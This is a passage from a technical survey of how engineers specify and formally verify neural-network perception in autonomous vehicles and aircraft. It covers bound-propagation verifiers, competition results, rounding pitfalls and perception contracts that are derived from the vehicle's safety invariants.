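The engineers can then combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until". One example requires that a robot gripper never hold the object. The reference images show the object not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four consecutive frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds ε, so the program reports a violation at that frame, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

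Kapoor and colleagues set ε from recordings in which they know when the condition is true. One method balances missed events against false alarms, and another accepts more false alarms to miss fewer events. In a simulated navigation task with 100 recorded runs, the second method raised the share of goal arrivals detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 87% to 79%.

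On recordings of real robot arms, the program matched the correct labels 94% of the time on average, compared with 57% for a general model that answers questions about images. The program identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings. Its lowest score was 0.593 out of 1, on a simulated task in which a robot sorts coloured blocks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard for people to interpret, and that the method works only if the encoder separates the situations that matter.

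They did not test it on road vehicles, where that separation would be harder to establish. An engineer could write "always keep away from pedestrians" and supply a hundred reference photographs of pedestrians, but the encoder would determine which new images count as similar. If it placed an image of a wheelchair user far from all hundred, the program would treat the road as clear. The grounding problem remains because the definition of a pedestrian is now inside the encoder.

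## Proving a stated property of a trained network

A trained network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs. Once engineers have written a requirement such as local robustness, they can therefore try to prove that a particular network f meets it. The statement to prove is

for every x in X: ψ(f(x))

where X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. As Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note, membership of X is the precondition and ψ the postcondition. For local robustness, X is the set of images within ε of a given one, and ψ fixes the answer.

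Proving a property of a trained network is in one way easier than proving Hoare's division program correct. Most perception networks have no loops, so they always finish and the proof needs no loop invariant. But each ReLU can double the number of cases the proof must cover.

A network with one input is enough to show the methods:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), for x from 0 to 1

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.3. It holds because y falls from 1 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises back to 1. This is easy to see on a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs.

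### Solving by cases

Bollig writes a ReLU with input z and output y as a formula with two cases:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

Within each case, all the constraints are linear, and standard algorithms solve them quickly. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Two ReLUs give up to four cases, but only two remain here because 1 − x is never negative. If x ≤ 0.5, then y = 1 − x, and y > 1.3 would require x < −0.3. If x > 0.5, then y = x, and y > 1.3 would require x > 1.3. Both ranges lie outside X, so there is no counterexample.

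A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids listing most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to let a trial solution temporarily break the two-case rule for some ReLUs. It then repairs these ReLUs one at a time and splits into cases only where the repairs keep failing.

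Even so, the worst case remains bad. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the Reluplex paper with proving that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a famously hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute a clause:

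a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

Another ReLU can exclude values between 0 and 1, since v − ReLU(2v − 1) is zero only when v is 0 or 1. The resulting network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could check every network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. This result is about the hardest networks, and a network trained to find cars may be much easier to check.

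### Bounding the output

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by computing a range that contains every possible output. Its simplest form passes an interval through each layer. In the example, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU yields at most 1. The second also yields at most 1, so y ≤ 2.

That bound is true but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.3. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as if both could reach 1 at the same x.

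A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, so the result "y ≤ 2" leaves the property undecided and is not evidence of a fault.

Branch and bound is a way to get further. The verifier splits X into pieces and computes a bound for each:

| Range of x | First ReLU at most | Second ReLU at most | Bound on y |
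|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Splitting at 0.5 lowers the overall bound from 2 to 1.5. Splitting the right half again at 0.75 lowers it to 1.25, which proves the property. Proving a tighter limit takes more splits. If the last piece has width w, its bound is 1 + w, so proving y ≤ 1.01 requires a last piece no wider than 0.01. No finite number of such splits proves y ≤ 1, although it is true.

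### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each neuron's value with linear formulas in the original input instead of a pair of numbers. On the range from 0.5 to 1, neither ReLU changes its input, so the formulas add up to (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. The upper bound is therefore 1, the true maximum.

If a ReLU's input z can have either sign, lying between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

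λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

On the range from 0 to 1, the first ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (2x − 1 + 1)/2 = x. Adding the second ReLU's upper line, 1 − x, gives y ≤ 1. CROWN therefore finds the true maximum of this network without splitting.

The lower bound is 0 when λ is 0 or 1, but when λ is 0.5 it is 0.5, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best λ for each ReLU.

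In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the verifier usually has to split the problem into pieces. Splitting the input range works for a single number but is impractical for a one-megapixel colour image, where halving the range of each value once produces 2 to the power 3,000,000 pieces. Verifiers for images therefore usually split on whether a ReLU's input is positive. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for thousands of these pieces at once on a graphics processor. Splitting on ReLUs is complete in principle, because enough splits fix the sign of every ReLU's input, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

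Memory is another limit, because standard versions keep all the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that a single layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They split the weights across two processors and got exactly the same bounds with 34 to 39% less peak memory on wide networks. Splitting the coefficients as well nearly halved peak memory in one test, but made the bounds for a deeper network far too wide to use.

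### What current tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020, on networks and properties that mostly come from researchers and companies. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 round in Lisbon, for which the organisers again ran every tool on Amazon's cloud computers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) break down the 2025 results by benchmark.

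Seven tools completed the 2025 round. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, about 95% of them. This sounds better than it is, since 1,080 problems used networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on some larger or more relevant benchmarks were:

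| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign detection (CCTSDB-YOLO) | 100,000 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classification | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | reduced YOLOv2 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
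| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network in the table had no undecided problems. The size of X often matters more. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel can change. In another benchmark, on indoor robots, X covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

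The traffic-sign classifiers label German road signs in images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels. The two larger ones reach about 95% and 96% accuracy on German test images. The property was local robustness for nine images, each with five values of ε from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems and proved none. Nine problems used ε = 1, so at least seven of those had counterexamples. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, changing them by at most one step was enough to change the label in those cases. Nine images are a small sample, but the result shows that high test accuracy implies little about robustness.

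For object detection, the researchers replaced most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels. In the camera model used earlier, a pedestrian 20 m away is 90 pixels tall and would not fit in such an image. The property is also weak, because it requires only that at least one box still identify the object after the permitted changes. Four tools each proved the property for between 40 and 71 of the 72 problems.

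The benchmark with a car ahead resembles the CAMUS requirement that perception recover a scene description from a simulated image. A trained generator draws a car at a given distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is always close to the given distance. Only five numbers vary, the distance and four values for the surroundings, which helps explain why several tools could decide all 21 problems. Twelve of the properties were false. As with CAMUS, the proofs of the other nine cover only images that the generator can draw.

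These shares do not predict how often a vehicle's perception network would pass, because the people who submit a benchmark choose its images, ε and time limit. For CIFAR-100, they also removed every problem that basic CROWN could prove.

### Errors in the verifiers

A reported proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. Some reported proofs have been wrong.

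SoundnessBench is a benchmark of 50 false properties with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 but falsely claimed to prove 12 other properties, and CORA found none and falsely claimed to prove 18. The scoring still gave NeuralSAT and CORA full points for these false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team had submitted the benchmark, so that tool's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' failures.

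The tool NNV reported the most proofs on YOLO, 71 of 72. It has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its count may not be comparable with the other tools' counts. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been wrong.

For the seL4 kernel, a separate program checked every step of the proof. Kaulen and colleagues name a similar longer-term goal, for verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check. Until verifiers do this, a safety case that relies on a reported proof also relies on the verifier having no bugs that could make the proof wrong.

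### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A correct proof may not cover the program in the car, because most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the car's computer rounds after each operation. A similar mismatch between mathematical and machine arithmetic caused the binary search failure in Java's library.

Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

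SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In real arithmetic, a larger input to SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never gives a smaller output. A program using 32-bit arithmetic violates this property, because it computes SoftSign(15) as 0.9375 but returns 0.93749994 for an input about 0.000003 larger.

An error in the seventh decimal place would hardly matter in the earlier example, where the proved bound of 1.25 is well below the limit of 1.3, but it matters when the bound is very close to the limit. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, and published a second set of scores that allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

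An attacker can also exploit rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1,000,000,000 + 1) − 1,000,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their output accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result mainly concerns manufacturers that buy networks from suppliers they do not fully trust.

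Verifying the program code itself would close the gap, because tools for ordinary C programs can model rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 pieces of network code, with at most 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Converting the network to integers may be more practical, and it removed the differences between backends in the Raspberry Pi experiment. However, the proof then has to be about the converted network.

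### A steering network in fog, at night and in low sun

All these methods leave engineers to choose the input set X. For an image, the usual choice is every combination of small pixel changes. If such a set were large enough to include the same road at night, it would also include countless images that no camera could record. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applies a much narrower set to end-to-end steering in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

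Their simulated car drove at a constant 20 mph, and a network controlled only its steering, using images from a front camera. The researchers used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. To keep these networks small enough to verify, the researchers trained them to imitate a larger network. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

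For each of many positions along the road, the simulator produced a clear image and an image in, say, fog from exactly the same position. The set X consists of the blends between them:

image(s) = clear + s · (fog − clear), for s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it has the simulator's full fog. X now depends on one number per position instead of thousands of pixels, so splitting the input works well. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and bounded the steering on each piece with basic CROWN.

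The condition ψ comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m, or 2.19 feet, on each side. For small angles, a constant steering error Δδ moves a car sideways by

v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, so an error of about 0.84° at the wheels uses up the whole 2.19 feet. They call a network certified for a condition if its average steering deviation along the route cannot exceed this tolerance, whatever the value of s at each position. The deviation is the difference from what the same network does in the clear image. Like invariance, this requirement compares two outputs of one network.

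The researchers also drove every network through three laps in each condition. Two networks, two roads and four conditions give 16 cases. In the four clear ones the certificate is empty, because the deviation of the clear image from itself is always zero. On the highway, verification and driving agreed in all six remaining cases. The arterial results were less tidy:

| Network | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Certified |
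|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | fog | left the lane | no |
| Clear-trained | night | left the lane | no |
| Clear-trained | low sun | left the lane | no |
| Mixed-trained | fog | 1.95 ft | no |
| Mixed-trained | night | 1.00 ft | no |
| Mixed-trained | low sun | 2.19 ft | yes |

The mixed-trained network drove cleanly in fog and at night but did not receive a certificate for either. No single strength s, applied to the whole road, broke the tolerance. But when the strength could differ at each position, the researchers found combinations for which the average deviation reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. A sound verifier must refuse a certificate when such combinations exist, so the refusals are not due to loose bounds. Real fog comes in patches, so varying the strength is reasonable, although patches that push the steering the same way at every position are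 unlikely.

The certificate is also a poor measure of how close the car came to the edge. The only certified case in the table used all 2.19 feet, while the night case used less than half and was not certified.

### Worse at half strength than at full strength

On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. Verification of the whole range found larger deviations at intermediate strengths, with 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun.

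Ghalan and colleagues say these intermediate values explain why the network left the lane on every lap in both conditions. That explanation is doubtful, because the simulator applied full fog and full low sun on those laps. At full strength the average deviation was within the tolerance, but the car still left the lane. This suggests that the criterion missed whatever went wrong at full strength, and that the refusal was right partly by luck. The researchers plan to drive laps at the intermediate strengths next.

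One possible reason is the averaging. Neighbouring positions are 1.6 seconds apart, and the arterial has 133 of them. Suppose the steering is off by ten times the tolerance at one position and correct everywhere else. The average is only 0.08 of the tolerance, but by the formula above, the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds if it held that error. Errors to the left and right also cancel out. The researchers first tried limiting the error on the worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. Averaging matches the driving results better, but a proof about the average doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

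Some arterial verdicts also depend on the choice of T. The researchers fitted 1.85 seconds to the highway results and used it unchanged on the arterial, which is better than fitting it twice. They report that all the highway verdicts would be the same over a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds. The tolerance grows as T shrinks, and with T = 1.5 every relative deviation falls by about a third. The fog value falls from 1.01 to 0.66, and the two combinations that kept the mixed-trained network from getting its certificates fall to about 0.8, so all three are within the tolerance. The highway data therefore cannot settle these arterial verdicts. The low-sun value falls from 1.87 to 1.23 and still exceeds the tolerance, so the finding that a middle strength can be worse than full strength does not depend on which of the two T values is used.

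The blends are another approximation. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. If full fog lets through 50% of the light from objects 20 m away, and so 12.5% from 60 m, a half-strength blend lets through 75% and 56%. Real fog thin enough to let through 75% at 20 m would let through only 42% at 60 m, so distant lane markings are clearer in the blend than they should be. The researchers had tried a physical formula for fog that matched the simulator's images fairly well, but they dropped it because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Blending avoids that mismatch at both ends of the range, but it doesn't show that the images in between look like any real weather.

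In this study, "low sun" on the arterial meant a sun angle that put the whole road in shadow, not glare that can hide a pedestrian. The researchers list glare, rain and snow among the conditions still to be covered, and all their evidence comes from the simulator.

With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, there are 10 to the power 133 combinations, far too many to test by driving. The verifier needed only a few minutes per case. But because the criterion is an average, the worst combination is the worst strength at each position, and running the network on 1,330 blended images would find it. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten. For a set with one number per position, testing a thousand strengths at each would also take little computation and would probably find the same failures. A proof should have a greater advantage for sets with several varying conditions,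 such as fog combined with glare, where a dense grid of tests soon becomes too large.

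## Deriving the allowed perception error from the vehicle's safety invariant

Ghalan and colleagues derived their limit on steering error from the width of the lane. Engineers can derive a limit for a perception component in a similar way. They choose an invariant for the whole vehicle, then work backwards through the vehicle's motion and controller to calculate which estimates would preserve it. The limit therefore depends on how the car uses an estimate.

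This is Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculation applied to a vehicle. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write it as

for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

Here S is the set of safe states, and wp(controller)(S) contains the estimates for which the controller's command leads to another safe state. This precondition of the controller becomes the postcondition of perception.

### Braking for a stationary obstacle

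A car travels at speed v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle at distance d and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2·5) = 40 m, so the invariant is

d ≥ v²/10

Every 0.1 seconds the controller either holds the speed or brakes fully. Holding the speed brings the car 2 m closer, so it preserves the invariant if d ≥ 42. Full braking preserves the invariant whenever d ≥ 40, because in 0.1 seconds the car slows to 19.5 m/s and covers 1.975 m, and its stopping distance falls by the same amount.

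The controller receives only an estimate d̂. Suppose it holds the speed only if d̂ is at least 45 m. An estimate can then do harm only by making the controller hold the speed when the true distance is below 42 m, so it is harmless if

d ≥ 42 or d̂ < 45

This condition is a perception contract. It formally limits how far the estimate may differ from ground truth, and meeting that limit is sufficient to maintain the vehicle's safety invariant.

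| True distance | Estimate | Command | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | nothing detected | hold speed | met |
| 43 m | 46 m | hold speed | met |
| 41 m | 44 m | brake | met |
| 41 m | 47 m | hold speed | broken |
| 41 m | nothing detected | hold speed | broken |
| 80 m | 30 m | brake | met |

An overestimate of up to 3 m is always harmless, because an estimate of at least 45 m then means a true distance of at least 42 m. A missed obstacle counts as an infinite estimate, which is harmless at 100 m but breaks the contract below 42 m. With correct estimates, the car starts braking when the obstacle is between 43 and 45 m away. The controller can therefore miss the obstacle in one frame, and sometimes in two, without putting the invariant at risk.

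Underestimating the distance to an obstacle causes only needless braking. A component that always reports an obstacle at zero metres therefore satisfies the contract, although the car never moves. The contract is only a partial specification, so engineers need a separate limit on false alarms.

The allowed error depends on the controller and the speed. If the controller always keeps 5 m more than the stopping distance, the allowed overestimate is 5 − 0.1v, which is 4 m at 10 m/s and 2 m at 30 m/s. The controller in the earlier lorry example kept no margin, so any overestimate was harmful.

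The example also shows a gap in Rueß and Burton's formula, which, read literally, permits the same set of estimates in every safe state. But an estimate of 50 m is harmless when the true distance is 60 m and dangerous when it is 41 m. Only estimates below 45 m are harmless in every safe state, and a car limited to those estimates would always brake. A useful contract has to relate the estimate to the true state.

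Engineers can replace the controller without new evidence about perception if the new controller tolerates every estimate that the old one did. Lowering the threshold from 45 m to 43 m would violate this condition because it cuts the allowed overestimate from 3 m to 1 m. Rueß and Burton state the condition in reverse, apparently by mistake.

### Two obligations and an assumption

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turned this idea into a general method. They start from a controller that provably keeps an invariant when its perception is perfect. Two obligations then remain:

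- if every estimate meets the contract, the vehicle keeps its invariant
- every estimate that the perception component produces meets the contract

The first involves neither images nor a network, so engineers can try to prove it with existing tools. Nobody can prove the second, because nobody has a formal description of the images that a camera records in each state. Astorga and colleagues therefore test it on images with known ground truth. The contract refers to the true state, although the network never receives it. Astorga and colleagues compare the true state to a ghost variable in program verification, which appears in the proof but not in the running program.

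The main theorem is that the vehicle is safe if both obligations hold. The proof resembles Hoare's loop rule, with one pass through the driving loop instead of one pass through the program. The proof assumes that the mathematical model covers everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do.

That assumption can fail even when perception works perfectly. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet, so the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is then 50 m, but the controller still doesn't brake until the estimate falls below 45 m. With perfect estimates, the car hits the obstacle at between 6 and 7.5 m/s, and the contract holds at every step until the invariant's margin is gone. A delay of 0.2 seconds between the image and the brakes would have a similar effect, because the car travels 4 m in that time.

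Engineers can include such effects in the model. Astorga and colleagues suggest letting the model vehicle skid up to some limit, without describing how wet the road is. This makes the car more cautious. If the model allows for braking at only 2 m/s², it needs an invariant of 100 m at the same speed.

### Finding a contract for a lane-keeping car

Astorga and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, from which the system estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. A standard formula, the Stanley controller, sets the steering every 0.05 seconds. The invariant uses a measure of how far the car is from driving straight along the centre:

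V = √(distance² + angle²), in metres and radians

V after a step ≤ the larger of V before it and ρ

With ρ = 0, V may never rise. Even very accurate perception breaks this rule near the centre. If the car is 2 cm to the right and the estimate puts it 2 cm to the left, the controller steers right and V rises. With ρ = 1, V may rise as long as it stays at or below 1.

This relaxed invariant is still strong enough to meet the stated safety requirement, which is that the car's midpoint stays within 2 m of the centre. At 2 m, half the car would already be in the next lane. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre and at an angle of at most 15°, so V is at most 1.23, and the midpoint can never be more than 1.23 m from the centre.

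The researchers generated 24,144 images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They ran LaneNet on each image and recorded the true values with the estimates. They then divided the car's possible distances and angles into 40 regions and searched for a contract in each, using two programs that take turns:

1. A learner builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that accepts all the harmless pairs of truth and estimate collected so far and rejects all the dangerous ones.
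2. An optimisation solver, Gurobi, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the dangerous pairs and builds a new tree. Otherwise the tree becomes the contract.

In the braking example, the first tree might accept every pair. The solver could then return a true distance of 41 m with an estimate of 50 m, and the next tree would have to exclude that pair.

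LaneNet's estimates broke the invariant for some images in 18 regions under the strict invariant and in 10 under the relaxed one. When the car is near the edge of the road and faces away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. Astorga and colleagues state that the complete system is not safe. For the regions with violations, they looked for a contract that accepts only the harmless pairs.

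The table gives the number of regions in which the search succeeded. Some trees could test only the two errors (the differences between truth and estimate), while others could use all four true and estimated values separately.

| Invariant | Speed | Values tested | Regions without violations | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 2.8 m/s | errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| strict | 2.8 m/s | all four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
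| relaxed | 2.8 m/s | errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| relaxed | 2.8 m/s | all four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| relaxed | 2.5–3.0 m/s | errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| relaxed | 2.5–3.0 m/s | all four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The search found suitable contracts for 26 regions at 2.8 m/s, but for 30 over the whole range of speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. A contract that works over the whole range also works at 2.8 m/s, so the search at that speed missed suitable contracts for the other four regions. The paper's running text gives 30 in both cases. Average search times ranged from about one minute to 17 minutes per region.

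One of the contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and points towards it at an angle of 6° to 9°. As long as the two errors add up to less than 0.163, in mixed metres and radians, its only requirement is

heading error < 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°

Larger combined errors must pass two further tests. The heading limit applies in only one direction, as in the braking example. A positive error turns the steering away from the centre, while a negative error turns it towards the centre, which is harmless for one step of 0.05 seconds. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, although people can read them.

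Even the proof that a contract preserves the invariant has a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. The researchers accepted the contract when a second solver, Z3, showed that all the counterexamples were false, but they conceded that "technically, we have not proven the contract to be safe".

### Testing the contract on new drives

To test the contracts on new images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds. For each pair of truth and estimate, they compared the contract's result with a direct check of whether the estimate preserved the invariant. Under the relaxed invariant, the two agreed for about 99.9% of pairs in regions without violations in the training data. In the other regions, they agreed for 80% of pairs when the trees used only the errors and 89% when the trees used all four values. Under the strict invariant,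 agreement was as low as 54% for one of the four combinations of region type and tree inputs.

If a contract is valid, an estimate that it accepts cannot break the invariant, so each disagreement must be a harmless estimate that the contract rejected. The 99.9% therefore means that the contracts rarely rejected harmless estimates, not that LaneNet met the contracts 99.9% of the time. There is also no proof that LaneNet meets them on any image outside the tests.

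A contract can reveal a fault that a check of the vehicle's behaviour misses. In one test image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet finds only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The car therefore keeps its heading when it should steer right. At low speed this does not break the invariant, so checking the invariant alone misses the error. The contract rejects the estimate because the same error would break the invariant at a higher speed.

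The method also worked on a simulated farm robot that uses a different network to follow rows of maize. Using all four values, the search found contracts in all 25 regions. Both vehicles move slowly and have only two quantities to estimate.

### Landing an aircraft

Landing requirements are a natural starting point for a contract because they concern the aircraft's motion. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) sets limits on the deviation from the glide path, on the touchdown point, and on the speed just before and after touchdown. It uses these requirements and a tool called Breach to search for failures.

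Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a proof in *Refining Perception Contracts*. Their simulated aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft's state has six variables, compared with three in the earlier lane-keeping work.

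The contract gives a range of estimates for each true state, fitted to samples so that a chosen share of the sampled estimates falls inside. A program calculated everywhere the aircraft could go if perception returned any estimate in the range. If some paths left the boxes, the program divided the starting positions into smaller sets, removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fitted a new contract.

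After 12 rounds, the method found a set of lighting conditions for which every calculated path stayed in the boxes. It had removed a region with normal daylight and the sun at an angle of about 14° to 23°, because glare hid the key points on the runway. Perception worked at the same sun angles when the surroundings were dimmer. The method could find this combination because the sun's angle was one of its two lighting parameters. The aircraft broke the requirement in eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions.

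The proof again depends on every perception estimate lying inside the contract, but the contract covered only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside it, or roughly 14 per landing. The proof therefore did not apply to a typical landing, although the aircraft met the requirement in all 30. Meeting the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a brief violation need not cause harm. For a racing drone with 12 state variables, the researchers lowered the target coverage to 70% because its perception was so sensitive.

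### Lyapunov contracts

An invariant keeps a vehicle out of danger but does not make it reach its goal. Li and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 paper with Lyapunov perception contracts. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is small in a target region and larger elsewhere. If V keeps falling fast enough outside the region, the vehicle approaches the region. The contract again gives a range of estimates for each true state, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

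- perception returns an estimate in the range, in every permitted environment
- V falls outside the target region for every estimate in the range

A target that requires progress rules out useless solutions, such as a car that always reports an obstacle and never moves. The landing aircraft should be within 3.6 m of a target that moves along the approach path at 10 m/s. To check the second condition, the researchers divided the states into small cells and bounded the rate at which V changes in each cell by applying CROWN to the equations of motion, not to the perception network. A program reduced the permitted environments until the condition held. In the Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, those environments varied in brightness and snow cover.

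The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers required V to fall by only 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 m off the path has a V of at least 50, and V is 6.48 at the edge of the target region. Over the 230-second approach, the proof guarantees a fall of only 0.23. The real aircraft probably returns to the path much faster, but the condition does not require it. The first condition also rests on samples, so it holds only for a stated share of estimates, with a stated confidence.

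### Acting without the ground truth

A car on the road cannot check any of these contracts directly, because it does not know the true state. Astorga and colleagues propose checking them where extra sensors measure the car's position, for example on a test track. These checks provide evidence before deployment but do not protect the car afterwards.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. If perception is never wrong by more than 3 m, an estimate of 50 m means the obstacle is between 47 and 53 m away, and the controller uses 47 m.

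They tested this in the CARLA simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. Three roads, six types of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With two standard networks, YOLOv8n and LaneNet, it safely completed only the nine in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

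The researchers trained another network to produce the sets of possible states, using 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, instead of calculating the sets from a proved contract. The true state was in the set for 91.2% of the test data. According to Miao and colleagues, the correction failed in the remaining 12 scenarios because the true state was sometimes outside the set. A monitor cannot detect this while the vehicle is driving.

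One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for three, while the third had none in the same weather and on the same roads. This fits the idea that the harm from a perception error depends on the controller, although different controllers also take the car through different states.

Choosing the riskiest state works well for braking, because a command that is safe for a near obstacle is normally safe for a distant one. It works less well for steering. If the car could be 1.5 m to the right of the lane's centre or 1.4 m to the left, the first position is riskier, but steering left to correct it would push a car in the second position out of its lane. Miao and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They chose their risk formula by trial and error to fit this assumption.

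### Requirements written before the network exists

Astorga and colleagues fit their contracts to the errors of a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, calculates the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the vehicle safe, without using a network or images.

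The example is an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, which must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it. A network called TaxiNet estimates the distance and angle. Dividing each quantity into three ranges gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The controller commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right.

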